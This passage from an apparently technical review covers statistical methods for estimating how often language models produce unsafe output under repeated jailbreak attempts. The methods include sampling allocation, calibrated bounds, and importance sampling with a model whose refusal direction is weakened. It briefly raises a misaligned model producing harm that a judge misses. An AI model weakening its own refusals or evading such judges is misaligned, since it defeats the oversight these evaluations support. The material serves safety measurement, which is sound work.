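In the running example, half the prompts in a large fixed bank are easy and half are hard. The rule selects an easy prompt five times as often as a hard one, because $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$ and $\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\approx0.1$. With 1,000 attempts, plain random selection gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the bank's single-attempt rate. Adding perfect predictions lowers it to 1.1 points, and selecting by the rule as well lowers it to 0.9. This is an idealized limit, since an evaluator who knew every $p(x)$ would already know the rate. If the bank had only 1,000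 prompts, trying each once would also give 1.1 points without any predictions.

A real predictor can be confidently wrong. If it rates a prompt as almost certainly safe, the evaluator will hardly ever test it, and a single jailbreak there will have an enormous weight. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with uniform selection:

$$\pi^{(\tau)}(x)=(1-\tau)\,\pi(x)+\tau\,\frac{n_b}{N},$$

where $n_b$ is the expected number of tests. With $\tau=0.5$, no prompt's weight can be more than twice what it would be under uniform selection. With $\tau=0.05$, the limit is 20 times.

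Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, using a model that predicted respondents' approval of each candidate's political messaging from the respondents' backgrounds. For approval of Joe Biden's messaging, active selection needed over 85% fewer answers than ordinary random sampling to reach the same interval width. Random sampling with the same predictions needed only about a third more answers than active selection, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. The comparison doesn't count the answers used to train the model, which came from the other half of the survey. When they trained the model on only ten answers, active selection could do worse than random sampling with the same model. They fixed this by updating the model as new answers came in.

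*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) adapts the approach to language model benchmarks. Its predictions come from earlier models' results on the same questions. A statistical model describes each question by a few hidden skills it requires and each language model by its strength in those skills, then predicts which questions a new model will get right. After every answer, the method updates the new model's estimated strengths and selects the next question. It first favors questions that reveal these strengths, then moves toward the $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ rule. It may select the same question more than once. The evaluator knows the selection probability at each step, so the weighted estimate stays unbiased however poor the predictions are.

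The tests used two collections of about 12,000 and 9,500 questions, with 2,200 older models as the history and 2,200 newer ones to evaluate. With a complete history, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as uniform sampling to produce intervals of the same width. In the best case, it needed 1,500 questions where uniform sampling needed about 7,500. Its effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the strongest alternative method at each budget. Coverage stayed close to 95%, falling short by less than one point at the smallest budgets. These figures do not include the extra questions needed to tune the method on other models.

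The gain depends on the earlier results available. With only 0.1% of them, the advantage was small and disappeared at the two largest budgets. On a new benchmark with no earlier results, predictions transferred from another benchmark gave an effective sample size at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues say their method can't be expected to beat uniform sampling without earlier results or other predictive information. Hsu and Shekhar also found uniform selection hard to beat on some datasets. They designed mixed rules partly to keep the selection probabilities from becoming too uneven.

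A developer that runs the same jailbreak prompts against every new version of a model is well placed to use these methods, while a team testing a new attack for the first time may have little to base predictions on. Safety training can change a model's responses to many harmful prompts at once, so an older version's results may predict a newer one's poorly. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the savings could disappear. The experiments by Wu and colleagues also measured correct answers to benchmark questions, where success and failure were both common.

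If the evaluator combines unequal selection with early stopping, the selection and continuation probabilities multiply. Suppose a prompt had half the usual chance of selection, and its attack then had a 0.25 probability of continuing past the third failure. A jailbreak after that failure counts eight times as much as an earlier one on a prompt with the usual chance of selection.

Large weights cause more trouble when jailbreaks are rare. Suppose 1,000 tested prompts produce five jailbreaks, four with a weight of one and one with a weight of 20, and the predictions are all close to zero. The estimated rate is about 2.4%, but it would be 0.4% without the fifth jailbreak. The usual confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable when one result affects the estimate this much. Wu and colleagues also considered an interval based on a standard inequality, which is valid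 at any sample size. With 1,200 questions and $\tau=0.05$, its half-width was 157 percentage points, too wide to rule out any possible value.

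## How should a limited budget be spread over prompts and conversations?

Some attacks need many more attempts than others before their outcome is clear, so giving every prompt the same number of attempts wastes part of the budget. It is usually better to plan a length for each attack, then run a random sample of attacks to their planned lengths, sampling long ones less often. Randomly dropping unpromising conversations can save more. But no method can guarantee a large saving, because an evaluator can see a jailbreak on the last turn only after running every turn before it.

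### A bound for each prompt

Davidov and colleagues developed their way of allocating attempts for a task slightly different from estimating a jailbreak rate. They want to predict how long a new prompt will hold out before anyone tries it. For each prompt $x$ they compute a lower predictive bound $\hat L(x)$, a number of attempts chosen so that

$$P\big(T\ge \hat L(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new prompt $X$ from the same population. With $\alpha=0.1$, the time to jailbreak should be at least as large as the bound for 90% of new prompts. The event $T\ge \hat L$ still allows a jailbreak on attempt $\hat L$ itself, so a bound of 50 covers the first 49 responses.

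If the evaluator knew every $p(x)$, the bound would be easy to find. A hard prompt in the two-group population, with $p=0.01$, has a 90.4% chance of getting through ten attempts safely and an 89.5% chance of getting through eleven, so its 90% bound is 11. An easy prompt fails half the time on its first attempt, so its bound is 1, which is uninformative because no failure can come before the first attempt.

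In practice the evaluator has to predict $T$ from the text of the prompt, and the prediction may be poor. Davidov and colleagues therefore split their prompts into a training set and a calibration set. On the training set they sample many responses per prompt and fit a model that predicts quantiles of $T$. The predicted quantile $\hat q_\tau(x)$ is the number of attempts within which, according to the model, a jailbreak occurs with probability $\tau$. The bound $T \ge \hat q_{0.1}(x)$ holds for 90% of new prompts only if the model is accurate. They use the calibration set to check how often such bounds fail and to replace 0.1 with a level that gives 90% coverage.

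The calibration set is also where the budget matters, because the evaluator may have to make 399 attempts to learn whether a bound of 400 holds for a prompt.

### Fixing the stopping point before the attack

The procedure first sets a target length for each calibration prompt. The evaluator picks a fairly high level $\tau_{\text{prior}}$, above any level that calibration is likely to select, and a maximum length $M$. The target length of prompt $i$ is

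$$f_i=\min\{\hat q_{\tau_{\text{prior}}}(x_i),\,M\}.$$

The evaluator either skips prompt $i$ or, with probability $\pi_i$, attacks it until it produces a jailbreak or reaches $f_i$ attempts. Davidov and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing rule because their estimator uses a prompt only if its cap reaches the bound under test. Attempts that stop short of the bound, or go beyond every bound under consideration, add nothing to the estimate.

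For each candidate level $\tau$, the evaluator then estimates the share of prompts that a jailbreak reaches before the bound:

$$\hat\alpha(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{prompt } i \text{ attacked and } T_i<\hat f_\tau(x_i)\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $\hat f_\tau(x)$ is the predicted quantile, cut off at $M$. The factor $1/\pi_i$ is the usual inverse-probability weight. The evaluator raises $\tau$ until the estimated share would exceed $\alpha$ and keeps the last level that stays within the limit, $\hat\tau$. The bound for a new prompt is $\hat f_{\hat\tau}(x)$. Computing it takes one query to the prediction model and no responses from the target model.

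The remaining choice is the selection probabilities. If every bound fails equally often, at some rate $a$, then given the calibration prompts

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha)=\frac{a\bar w-a^2}{n},\qquad \bar w=\frac1n\sum_i\frac1{\pi_i}.$$

A smaller average weight $\bar w$ gives a more precise calibration. Davidov and colleagues therefore minimize $\bar w$ while keeping the expected total of the caps, $\sum_i f_i\pi_i$, within the budget $B$. At the minimum, one more attempt must reduce the sum of the weights equally wherever the evaluator spends it. Raising $\pi_i$ slightly reduces the weight at the rate $1/\pi_i^2$ and costs $f_i$ attempts, so $1/(\pi_i^2f_i)$ must be the same for all prompts with $\pi_i$ below 1. This gives

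$$\pi_i=\min\left\{1,\frac{c}{\sqrt{f_i}}\right\},$$

with $c$ set so that the caps use up the budget. An attack that is 16 times as long gets a quarter of the selection probability, so the evaluator still spends four times as much on it.

Suppose half of 1,000 calibration prompts have a target length of 25 and half have a target length of 400. Finishing every attack could take 212,500 attempts, and the evaluator has 50,000. With bounds that fail for 10% of prompts, the possible rules compare as follows:

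| Rule | Chance of attacking a short one | Chance of attacking a long one | Average weight | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every prompt | 0.24 | 0.24 | 4.25 | 2.0 points |
| Same expected attempts for every prompt | 1 | 0.125 | 4.50 | 2.1 points |
| Square-root rule | 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.13 | 1.7 points |
| Finish everything (over budget) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 points |

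Giving each prompt the same expected number of attempts leaves a quarter of the budget unused here, because a short attack can't use more than 25 attempts and the rule doesn't reassign the surplus to long attacks.

A design that draws random caps independently of the prompt does far worse. Suppose the caps follow a geometric distribution with mean 50, which uses the same budget. A cap then reaches 400 attempts with probability $0.98^{399}$, or about 1 in 3,200. One early jailbreak on a long prompt with such a cap would count as 3,200 prompts, which is more than the whole calibration set.

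If all target lengths are equal, the square-root rule selects every prompt with the same probability. The design is then a random subset of prompts with each attack run to its end.

### What 90% coverage promises

The calibrated bound comes with a guarantee that holds for any target model and for any prediction model, however inaccurate. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, coverage is at least

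$$1-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac1\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest possible weight. Under the square-root rule, $\gamma$ is at most $nM/B$ (or 1, if that is larger), so the evaluator controls it by choosing $M$. The last term can be large. For a nominal 90% bound and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives:

| Calibration prompts | Largest weight | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
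| 19,900 | 2 | 85.6% |
| 19,900 | 10 | 72.4% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 70.3% |
| 200 | 2 | 45.9% |

Actual coverage can be much closer to 90% than these worst-case figures. An evaluator who needs a formal guarantee of 90% coverage can set a higher nominal level, but with 200 calibration prompts no nominal level is high enough.

The guarantee requires that the prompts be drawn independently from one population and that the new prompt come from the same population. Attempts don't have to be independent, so the attacker may change tactics after a refusal, but the cap still can't depend on the responses.

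Even exact 90% coverage is an average over the population and may not hold for a particular prompt. Suppose the prediction model knows every $p(x)$ in the two-group population and the calibration set is very large. The easy prompts have a bound of 1, which never fails, so the bounds on hard prompts can fail 20% of the time and the overall failure rate will still meet the 10% target. Calibration therefore raises the bound for hard prompts from 11 to 23. Average coverage is 90.1%, but a hard prompt has only an 80.2% chance of getting through 22 attempts safely.

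This matters most when an evaluator picks the prompts with the highest bounds and calls them safe. In this example, those prompts are all hard ones, and their bounds fail 20% of the time instead of the stated 10%. Davidov and colleagues warn against this selection because coverage that holds across the whole population may not hold within a group chosen by its bounds. In an extreme case, the bound could fail every time for one prompt in ten and never for the rest, so a safety team that wants to know how one dangerous prompt behaves has to test that prompt.

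### The RealToxicityPrompts experiment

The main test of the method used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic language. Davidov and colleagues gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, to complete. An automatic classifier, Detoxify, labeled a completion unsafe if its toxicity score exceeded 0.5. The researchers used 50% of the sentences for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing.

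They compared three sets of bounds that aimed for 90% coverage. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious, so their bounds were lower than necessary. Calibration with random caps that ignored the prompt gave invalid bounds at small budgets, and its results varied a lot between runs. The square-root design kept coverage near 90% at every budget with little variation, and its bounds rose with the budget until they exceeded the uncalibrated ones. Each result covers five repetitions of the random sampling on a single split of the data.

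Part of that rise comes from the design. The team set $M$ so that the largest weight would be 2, which makes $M$ twice the average budget per calibration prompt. With an average of 100 attempts, no prompt could receive a bound above 200, however many attempts it would have survived. A larger $M$ allows higher bounds but also makes the weights larger. In a simulation with an average budget of 1,000 attempts per prompt, raising the largest weight raised the bounds but made coverage less stable.

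That simulation used 100,000 artificial prompts with rarer failures. Nine tenths had a $p(x)$ between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the rest between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Here the uncalibrated predictions missed the coverage target. The square-root design's coverage again stayed close to 90%, with less variation than rules that gave each prompt the same expected number of attempts. As the budget grew, its bounds approached the size of those from calibration with unlimited attempts.

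The calibration budget, however, excludes most of the sampling. Davidov and colleagues drew 500 responses for each of about 49,700 sentences to train the prediction model, or nearly 25 million responses. Calibration with an average of 100 attempts per prompt allows only about 2 million. They treat training as a separate budget and leave its allocation to future work. Separating the budgets makes sense for a company that will use the bounds on a long stream of new prompts. For an evaluator who only wants a population rate, the training responses would already be enough, since 500 attempts on each of 49,700 randomly drawn prompts give the jailbreak rate within 500 attempts with a standard error of at most 0.2 percentage points.

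The experiment also provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks. The prompts were ordinary sentence openings, nobody adapted them after a refusal, and the team treated the classifier's labels as correct. The experiment does show that the calibration works on real model output when new prompts resemble the old ones.

### Deciding during the conversation

A rule that fixes the cap in advance ignores the target model's responses. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduced DAPRO, which decides during the conversation whether to continue, so it can't assume that the cap is independent of the responses. Cheng and colleagues describe DAPRO as a method for estimating event rates that stays within budget only on average.

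Decisions of this kind leave the weighted jailbreak rate unbiased as long as the evaluator records the continuation probabilities and none of them is zero. The variance formula for weighted jailbreaks also shows which probabilities are best. Take a conversation that has produced no jailbreak in its first $t-1$ turns. Let $h_t$ be the chance of a jailbreak on turn $t$ given the conversation so far, and let $G_t$ be the probability that the evaluator is still watching. Turn $t$ costs $G_t$ attempts on average and contributes $h_t/G_t$ to the variance. Minimizing $h_t/G_t+\lambda G_t$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of an attempt, gives

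$$G_t=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{h_t}{\lambda}}\right\}.$$

The evaluator should continue a conversation with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of producing a jailbreak on the next turn. The square root appears for the same reason as in the rule for fixed caps. If one conversation is 100 times less likely than another to produce a jailbreak on the next turn, it should still have a tenth of the other's chance of continuing, not a hundredth.

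The saving depends on how much the responses reveal. In the two-group population with a limit of ten attempts, the rule gives these results:

| What the evaluator can see | Variance times cost | Standard error with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every attack runs to its end | 1.43 | 3.8 points |
| The number of failures so far | 1.30 | 3.6 points |
| The prompt's group, from the first refusal | 0.97 | 3.1 points |
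| The wrong group, from the first refusal | 4.99 | 7.1 points |

An evaluator who sees only the number of failures makes four attempts on every prompt that keeps failing, then drops some at random after each further failure. By the tenth attempt, about 42% of the attacks that have not yet succeeded are still running. This takes 9% fewer attempts than finishing every attack, for the same precision. If the first refusal reveals whether a prompt is easy or hard, the evaluator continues with all the easy prompts and 27% of the hard ones, and the saving grows to 33%. But if the refusals mislead the evaluator into dropping easy prompts and keeping hard ones, reaching the same precision takes 3.5 times as many attempts as finishing every attack.

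These figures are for an evaluator who knows the true risks. A real system has to estimate $h_t$ from earlier conversations, and a new attack or target model may make those estimates wrong. Setting a minimum continuation probability limits the effect of such errors.

A second difficulty with conversations is that an evaluator who stops one can't see its later turns, so the probability of still watching can never rise from one turn to the next. This causes no trouble in the two-group population, where the risk on the next attempt falls with every failure. But the risk rises when an attacker spends several turns building up to a request. If a jailbreak can come only on turn 20, the evaluator has to run the first 19 turns to see it, even though the absence of a jailbreak in those turns doesn't help to predict the outcome. Unless the early responses themselves help to predict it, the best rule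 is then to decide before the first turn whether to run the whole conversation.

### Tasks that arrive one by one

Another weakness of fixed calibration sets is that the prompts users send may change over time. Lotan and colleagues designed PROBE for a stream of tasks instead. It predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions an AI agent needs to complete each task and revises the bounds after every task. In their example, employees run agents on their own work and sometimes stop before the agent succeeds. The company can then continue some of these runs in a sandbox to check whether the predicted bound was right.

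The allocation adapts the all-or-nothing rule. For task $t$ with upper bound $U_t$, the system continues the run up to $U_t$ interactions with probability $\pi_t$ and otherwise stops. It chooses $\pi_t$ to reduce the expected shortfall in coverage while staying within the budget. Any budget left over from earlier tasks can be used for longer runs on later ones.

The system raises later bounds when a run shows that a bound was too low, and lowers them a little when a bound holds. It corrects the weighted result with a prediction to account for runs it did not continue, as an evaluator can do for abandoned attacks. Suppose the system continues a run with probability 0.25 and predicts a 20% chance that the bound is too low. If it doesn't continue, it records an error of 0.2. If it continues, it records $-0.6$ if the bound holds and 3.4 if the bound fails. These errors are right on average even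 if the 20% prediction is wrong. The system compares each error with a target of, say, 10% and adjusts the next bound accordingly.

The resulting guarantee concerns the average over the tasks that actually arrived, so it does not require them to come from a fixed population. It says nothing specific about the next task. It is also loose for short streams. One of its terms adds up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2t}{g_{\min}}\ln\frac1\delta}+\frac13\ln\frac1\delta$$

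errors over $t$ tasks, where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest allowed continuation probability. With $g_{\min}=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term alone allows about 25 points of extra failures after 1,000 tasks and 2.5 points after 100,000.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software engineering, answering questions with retrieved documents, and following instructions. Its coverage was closer to the target than a calibrated baseline's, and its bounds were tighter. On the software tasks, the baseline used weights without the prediction and produced bounds that were much too cautious. All of these experiments concern how soon an agent succeeds, whereas a safety team would need a lower bound on the time to jailbreak. An attacker, unlike a queue of programming tasks, may also change tactics in response to the model. The same updating method might work for jailbreaks, but Lotan and colleagues didn't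 test this.

### Average budgets and strict limits

A single campaign can exceed the budget even when the average campaign meets it. In the earlier example with 1,000 calibration prompts, an evaluator using the square-root rule attacks each short prompt with probability 0.8 and each long one with probability 0.2. The caps add up to 50,000 attempts on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,600, and their total exceeds 55,900 in roughly one campaign in twenty. The evaluator actually makes fewer attempts because some attacks end early in a jailbreak, but can't count on that when testing a well-defended model.

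If the caps are fixed, the evaluator can keep their total from exceeding 50,000 by drawing exactly 400 of the 500 short prompts and exactly 100 of the 500 long ones. This leaves each prompt's selection probability unchanged, but the selections are no longer independent. The coverage proof of Davidov and colleagues assumes independence, so their guarantee would need a new proof for this design.

A strict budget limit is harder to combine with decisions made during the conversation, because the number of attacks that continue depends on the responses. If the evaluator stops when the money runs out, conversations late in the queue are less likely to be finished, and their chance of being finished depends on how long the earlier ones lasted. The recorded probabilities then no longer match the actual ones, and weights based on them can bias the estimated jailbreak rate.

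Cheng and colleagues define a strict budget as one that holds for every possible set of outcomes and every random draw. Their design meets this definition by reserving enough attempts to finish each selected run at its maximum length. If a run ends early, an evaluator could use the leftover attempts on another run, but the repeated-run design they analyze leaves them unused. Lotan and colleagues control the expected number of attempts in their main method and treat a deterministic limit as an alternative.

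A large developer that runs tests every week can often use a budget that is met only on average, since overspending in one week tends to be offset by underspending in another. An outside evaluator with a fixed number of paid queries needs a strict limit that no run can exceed.

### When every jailbreak comes on the last turn

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues on abandoned runs gives a limit that no allocation rule can beat under a strict budget. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 conversations of up to 20 turns and can afford 2,000 attempts. That pays for $m=100$ complete conversations. With $N=1{,}000$ planned runs, the formula given earlier puts the worst-case mean squared error at no less than

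$$\frac{900\times1002}{6\times1000^2\times102}=0.00147.$$

The square root is 0.038, so no method can guarantee a root mean squared error below about 3.8 percentage points.

The proof assumes that every jailbreak comes on turn 20. The evaluator then learns nothing from a conversation that ends sooner, whatever rule ended it, and learns the outcome of at most 100 conversations. If every total from 0 to 1,000 jailbroken conversations is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate from 100 known outcomes has an average squared error equal to the value of the formula. For at least one total, the expected squared error must be at least as large as this average.

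The simplest design comes close to this limit. An evaluator who picks 100 of the 1,000 conversations at random and runs each to the end has a standard error of at most 4.7 points, reached when half of the conversations end in a jailbreak. By the same formula, any method that guarantees a standard error of at most 4.7 points for every possible set of outcomes needs a strict budget of at least 1,360 attempts. Even the best allocation with this guarantee could therefore save no more than about a third of the 2,000 attempts.

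Larger savings are possible only if the attacks have some regularity, such as jailbreaks that tend to come early or responses that help predict them. A reported 80% cut in the required budget therefore applies to the attacks and models in that experiment. It may not hold for a new attack that builds up to its request over many turns, or for a model that nobody has tested yet.

Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 attempts and uses the first 1,000 to run 1,000 conversations for one turn each. If 300 end in a jailbreak, the remaining 1,000 attempts are enough to continue a random 52 of the other 700 conversations through turn 20. If none of the 52 produces a jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share of the 700 that would produce one is 5.6%, which puts the rate for all 1,000 conversations between 30% and 34%. Using all 2,000 attempts on complete conversations would have finished about 140 of them,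 since some end on the first turn, and the estimated rate would have been uncertain by about 7 points in each direction.

Now suppose half of the survivors would produce a jailbreak on turn 20. The true rate is 65%, and the same plan estimates it with a standard error of 4.7 points, because all its data on the survivors come from 52 conversations. Running about 140 complete conversations would give a standard error of 3.7 points. First-turn results look identical in both cases, so the evaluator can't use them to tell which plan is better.

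## How can the rate be estimated when unsafe outputs are too rare to observe?

Plain sampling becomes expensive once a prompt's $p(x)$ is small. Relative to $p$ itself, the binomial standard error after $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{SE}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of unsafe responses, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 unsafe responses. At $p=0.0001$, that means about a million attempts at a single prompt. An evaluator who makes 10,000 attempts expects one unsafe response and has a 37% chance of seeing none, in which case they can only put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the rate.

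Probabilities this low seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack added, to five open-weight models. They first took one "greedy" response per request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and then 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Requests with an unsafe greedy response | Requests with at least one unsafe response in 10,000 |
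|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Brute-force sampling on this scale took more than 15 million responses. Most alternatives need fewer responses because they use a second model that produces unsafe output more often.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws responses from the less safe model and corrects for the substitution. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the target model gives response $y$ to the prompt, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the sampling model does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ unsafe and 0 otherwise. Then

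$$p=\sum_y P(y)h(y)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y).$$

The last sum is an average over responses from the sampling model. The evaluator can therefore draw $n$ responses from it and compute

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)h(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

If the sampling model gives a response 5,000 times as often as the target does, that response gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimator is unbiased as long as the sampling model can produce every unsafe response that the target can. Researchers can compute the weights because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

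Suppose the target gives unsafe output to some prompt with probability 0.0001, in one of two ways. It complies at once with probability 0.00002, and it warns the user and then complies anyway with probability 0.00008. The cost of estimating the total depends on how often the sampling model does each:

| Sampling model | Complies at once | Warns, then complies | Responses for a 10% relative standard error |
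|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.002% | 0.008% | 1,000,000 |
| Matched | 10% | 40% | 100 |
| Mismatched | 49.9% | 0.1% | 63,900 |
| Never warns | 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The matched model makes both kinds of unsafe response 5,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 0.0002. If 50 of 100 responses from this model are unsafe, the estimated rate is $0.5\times0.0002=0.0001$. Sampling directly from the original model would take about a million responses to get an equally precise estimate.

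The mismatched model also gives unsafe output half the time, but estimating the rate with it takes 639 times as many responses as with the matched one. This mismatch is plausible because removing a model's tendency to refuse may also remove its warnings.

### Why the estimate can be too low without warning

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain this difference. Let $r$ be the probability that the sampling model gives unsafe output. Then

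$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p^2}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right),\qquad D=\sum_{y\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{P(y\mid\text{unsafe})^2}{Q(y\mid\text{unsafe})}-1.$$

The first part shrinks as unsafe output becomes more common. The second part depends on $D$, which measures how much the two models' mixes of unsafe responses differ and is zero if they are identical. Both sampling models in the example have $r=0.5$, so the first part is 1 for each. $D$ is zero for the matched model and 319 for the mismatched one.

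An evaluator who draws 100 responses from the mismatched model will usually not notice the problem. In about 90% of tests, no response contains a warning followed by compliance. The evaluator sees about 50 responses that comply at once, each with a weight of 0.00004, and estimates $p$ at about 0.00002, with a 95% interval from 0.000016 to 0.000024. The true value is 0.0001. In the remaining tests, at least one response gives a warning and then complies, and its weight of 0.08 pushes the estimate above 0.0008. The estimator is still unbiased because a few estimates that are far too high balance many that are five times too low.

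The error also affects estimates of the risk over many attempts. With $p=0.0001$, this prompt has a 9.5% chance of producing unsafe output at least once in 1,000 attempts, but the usual estimate would put that chance at 2%.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size of the unsafe responses,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals their number if the weights are all the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. With 50 weights of 0.00004 and one of 0.08, it is only 1.05, a clear sign of trouble. But if the response with the large weight never turns up, the effective sample size is a reassuring 50. For this reason, Yang and colleagues caution that observed weights can't certify that the sampling model covers the failures nobody has observed.

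Long responses make the problem worse because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If every token in a 200-token response is 5% more likely under the target than under the sampling model, the response has a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A sampling model can therefore be close to the target at every token and still produce some complete responses far too rarely.

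Widening the definition of failure has the same effect as an unseen type of failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text. With the original toxicity threshold, the estimate was within 3.2% of a brute-force reference. When they lowered the threshold in three steps and reused the same samples, the estimates were 20%, 36% and 58% too low. The sampling model had concentrated on text that met the original threshold, so it rarely produced the milder cases that the lower thresholds added.

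### From rare tokens to harmful responses

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024), introduced this kind of problem for language models in a much simpler setting. They drew random inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a small model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. The model always gave the same answer to the same input, so only the inputs were random. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured these with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

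Importance sampling beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail, and both did better than plain sampling. The importance samplers have to find inputs that trigger the rare token, which Wu and Hilton recognize as ordinary red-teaming, so they can fail when those inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, even though that output's probability is easy to calculate.

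Parulekar and Liu (2026) examined this failure in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. On the same benchmark, the importance samplers often found no trigger for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. The original scoring adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator doesn't have. The best method also depended on how the scoring weighted errors. One of the activation-based methods tended to overestimate, and it scored best when underestimates were penalized heavily, as a cautious safety evaluator might want.

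Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to full responses that a judge labels as harmful. They estimate $p(x)$ for a fixed prompt. To create the sampling model, they weaken a direction in the target's internal activations that is associated with refusing, by an adjustable amount. To keep the sampling close to the target, they also mix the target's token probabilities into the altered model's and switch back to the target after the first part of the response.

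The mixing guarantees that the sampling model can produce anything the target can, but the weights can still be very large. If the target supplies a tenth of the probability at each token, no token has a weight above 10, but the limit for a 100-token response is $10^{100}$, so the settings matter a great deal. The team chose them with the cross-entropy method, which weights harmful responses from many candidate settings and picks the setting that makes those responses most likely. They did this on 10% of the requests and used one sampling model per target for all 313. On every target, the chosen setting had a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

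For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an importance sampling estimate from 1,000 weighted responses with a plain sampling estimate from 10,000, and most of the pairs agreed closely. They report that importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. They also tried the method on sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each and two target models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

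The comparison is weakest when harmful responses are rare, which is when the method is most needed. It leaves out every request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples, so only about 85 of the 313 requests remain for Phi-4 and about 56 for Olmo 3. At a true probability of 0.01%, more than a third of requests would drop out by chance, and the reference values for the rest would be too high on average. Even with ten harmful responses in 10,000, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works at probabilities around 1%, but much weaker evidence at 0.01%.

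A later experiment in the same paper provides a more independent check. The team had another language model, Grok 3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to disguise them. Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%, though the first figure is too small to verify by sampling and could easily be far too low. For 100 requests, the team then directly sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. The estimates therefore did identify more dangerous rewordings, though this doesn't show how accurate they were.

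The paper lists several limits. The method needs access to the target model's parameters. The judge can be wrong, and a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge doesn't recognize. The test questions came from fixed datasets, not from real use. The experiments covered only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. The formula extends to conversations if a simulated user writes the user's messages, but the importance weight is then a product over every turn.

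### Retests and rival methods

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B and got much less accurate results. They used StrongREJECT requests, 1,024 samples per run and a reference from 10,000 plain responses. The errors below are for the average of five runs. The last column, calculated from the binomial formula, gives the typical difference from the same reference if all five runs had used plain sampling:

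| Kind of harm | Reference rate | Unsafe share in the weighted method's samples | Error of the weighted method | Typical error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 31% | 11% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 44% | 9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 129% | 34% |

The third column probably explains the poor results. In two of the three cases, the sampling model, which was meant to be unsafe, gave unsafe output less often than the target itself, so weighting its responses could only add noise. The retest, run by the developers of a rival method, shows that the tuning can fail but not what a well-tuned sampling model could achieve. An evaluator can catch this particular failure by checking how often the sampling model gives unsafe output.

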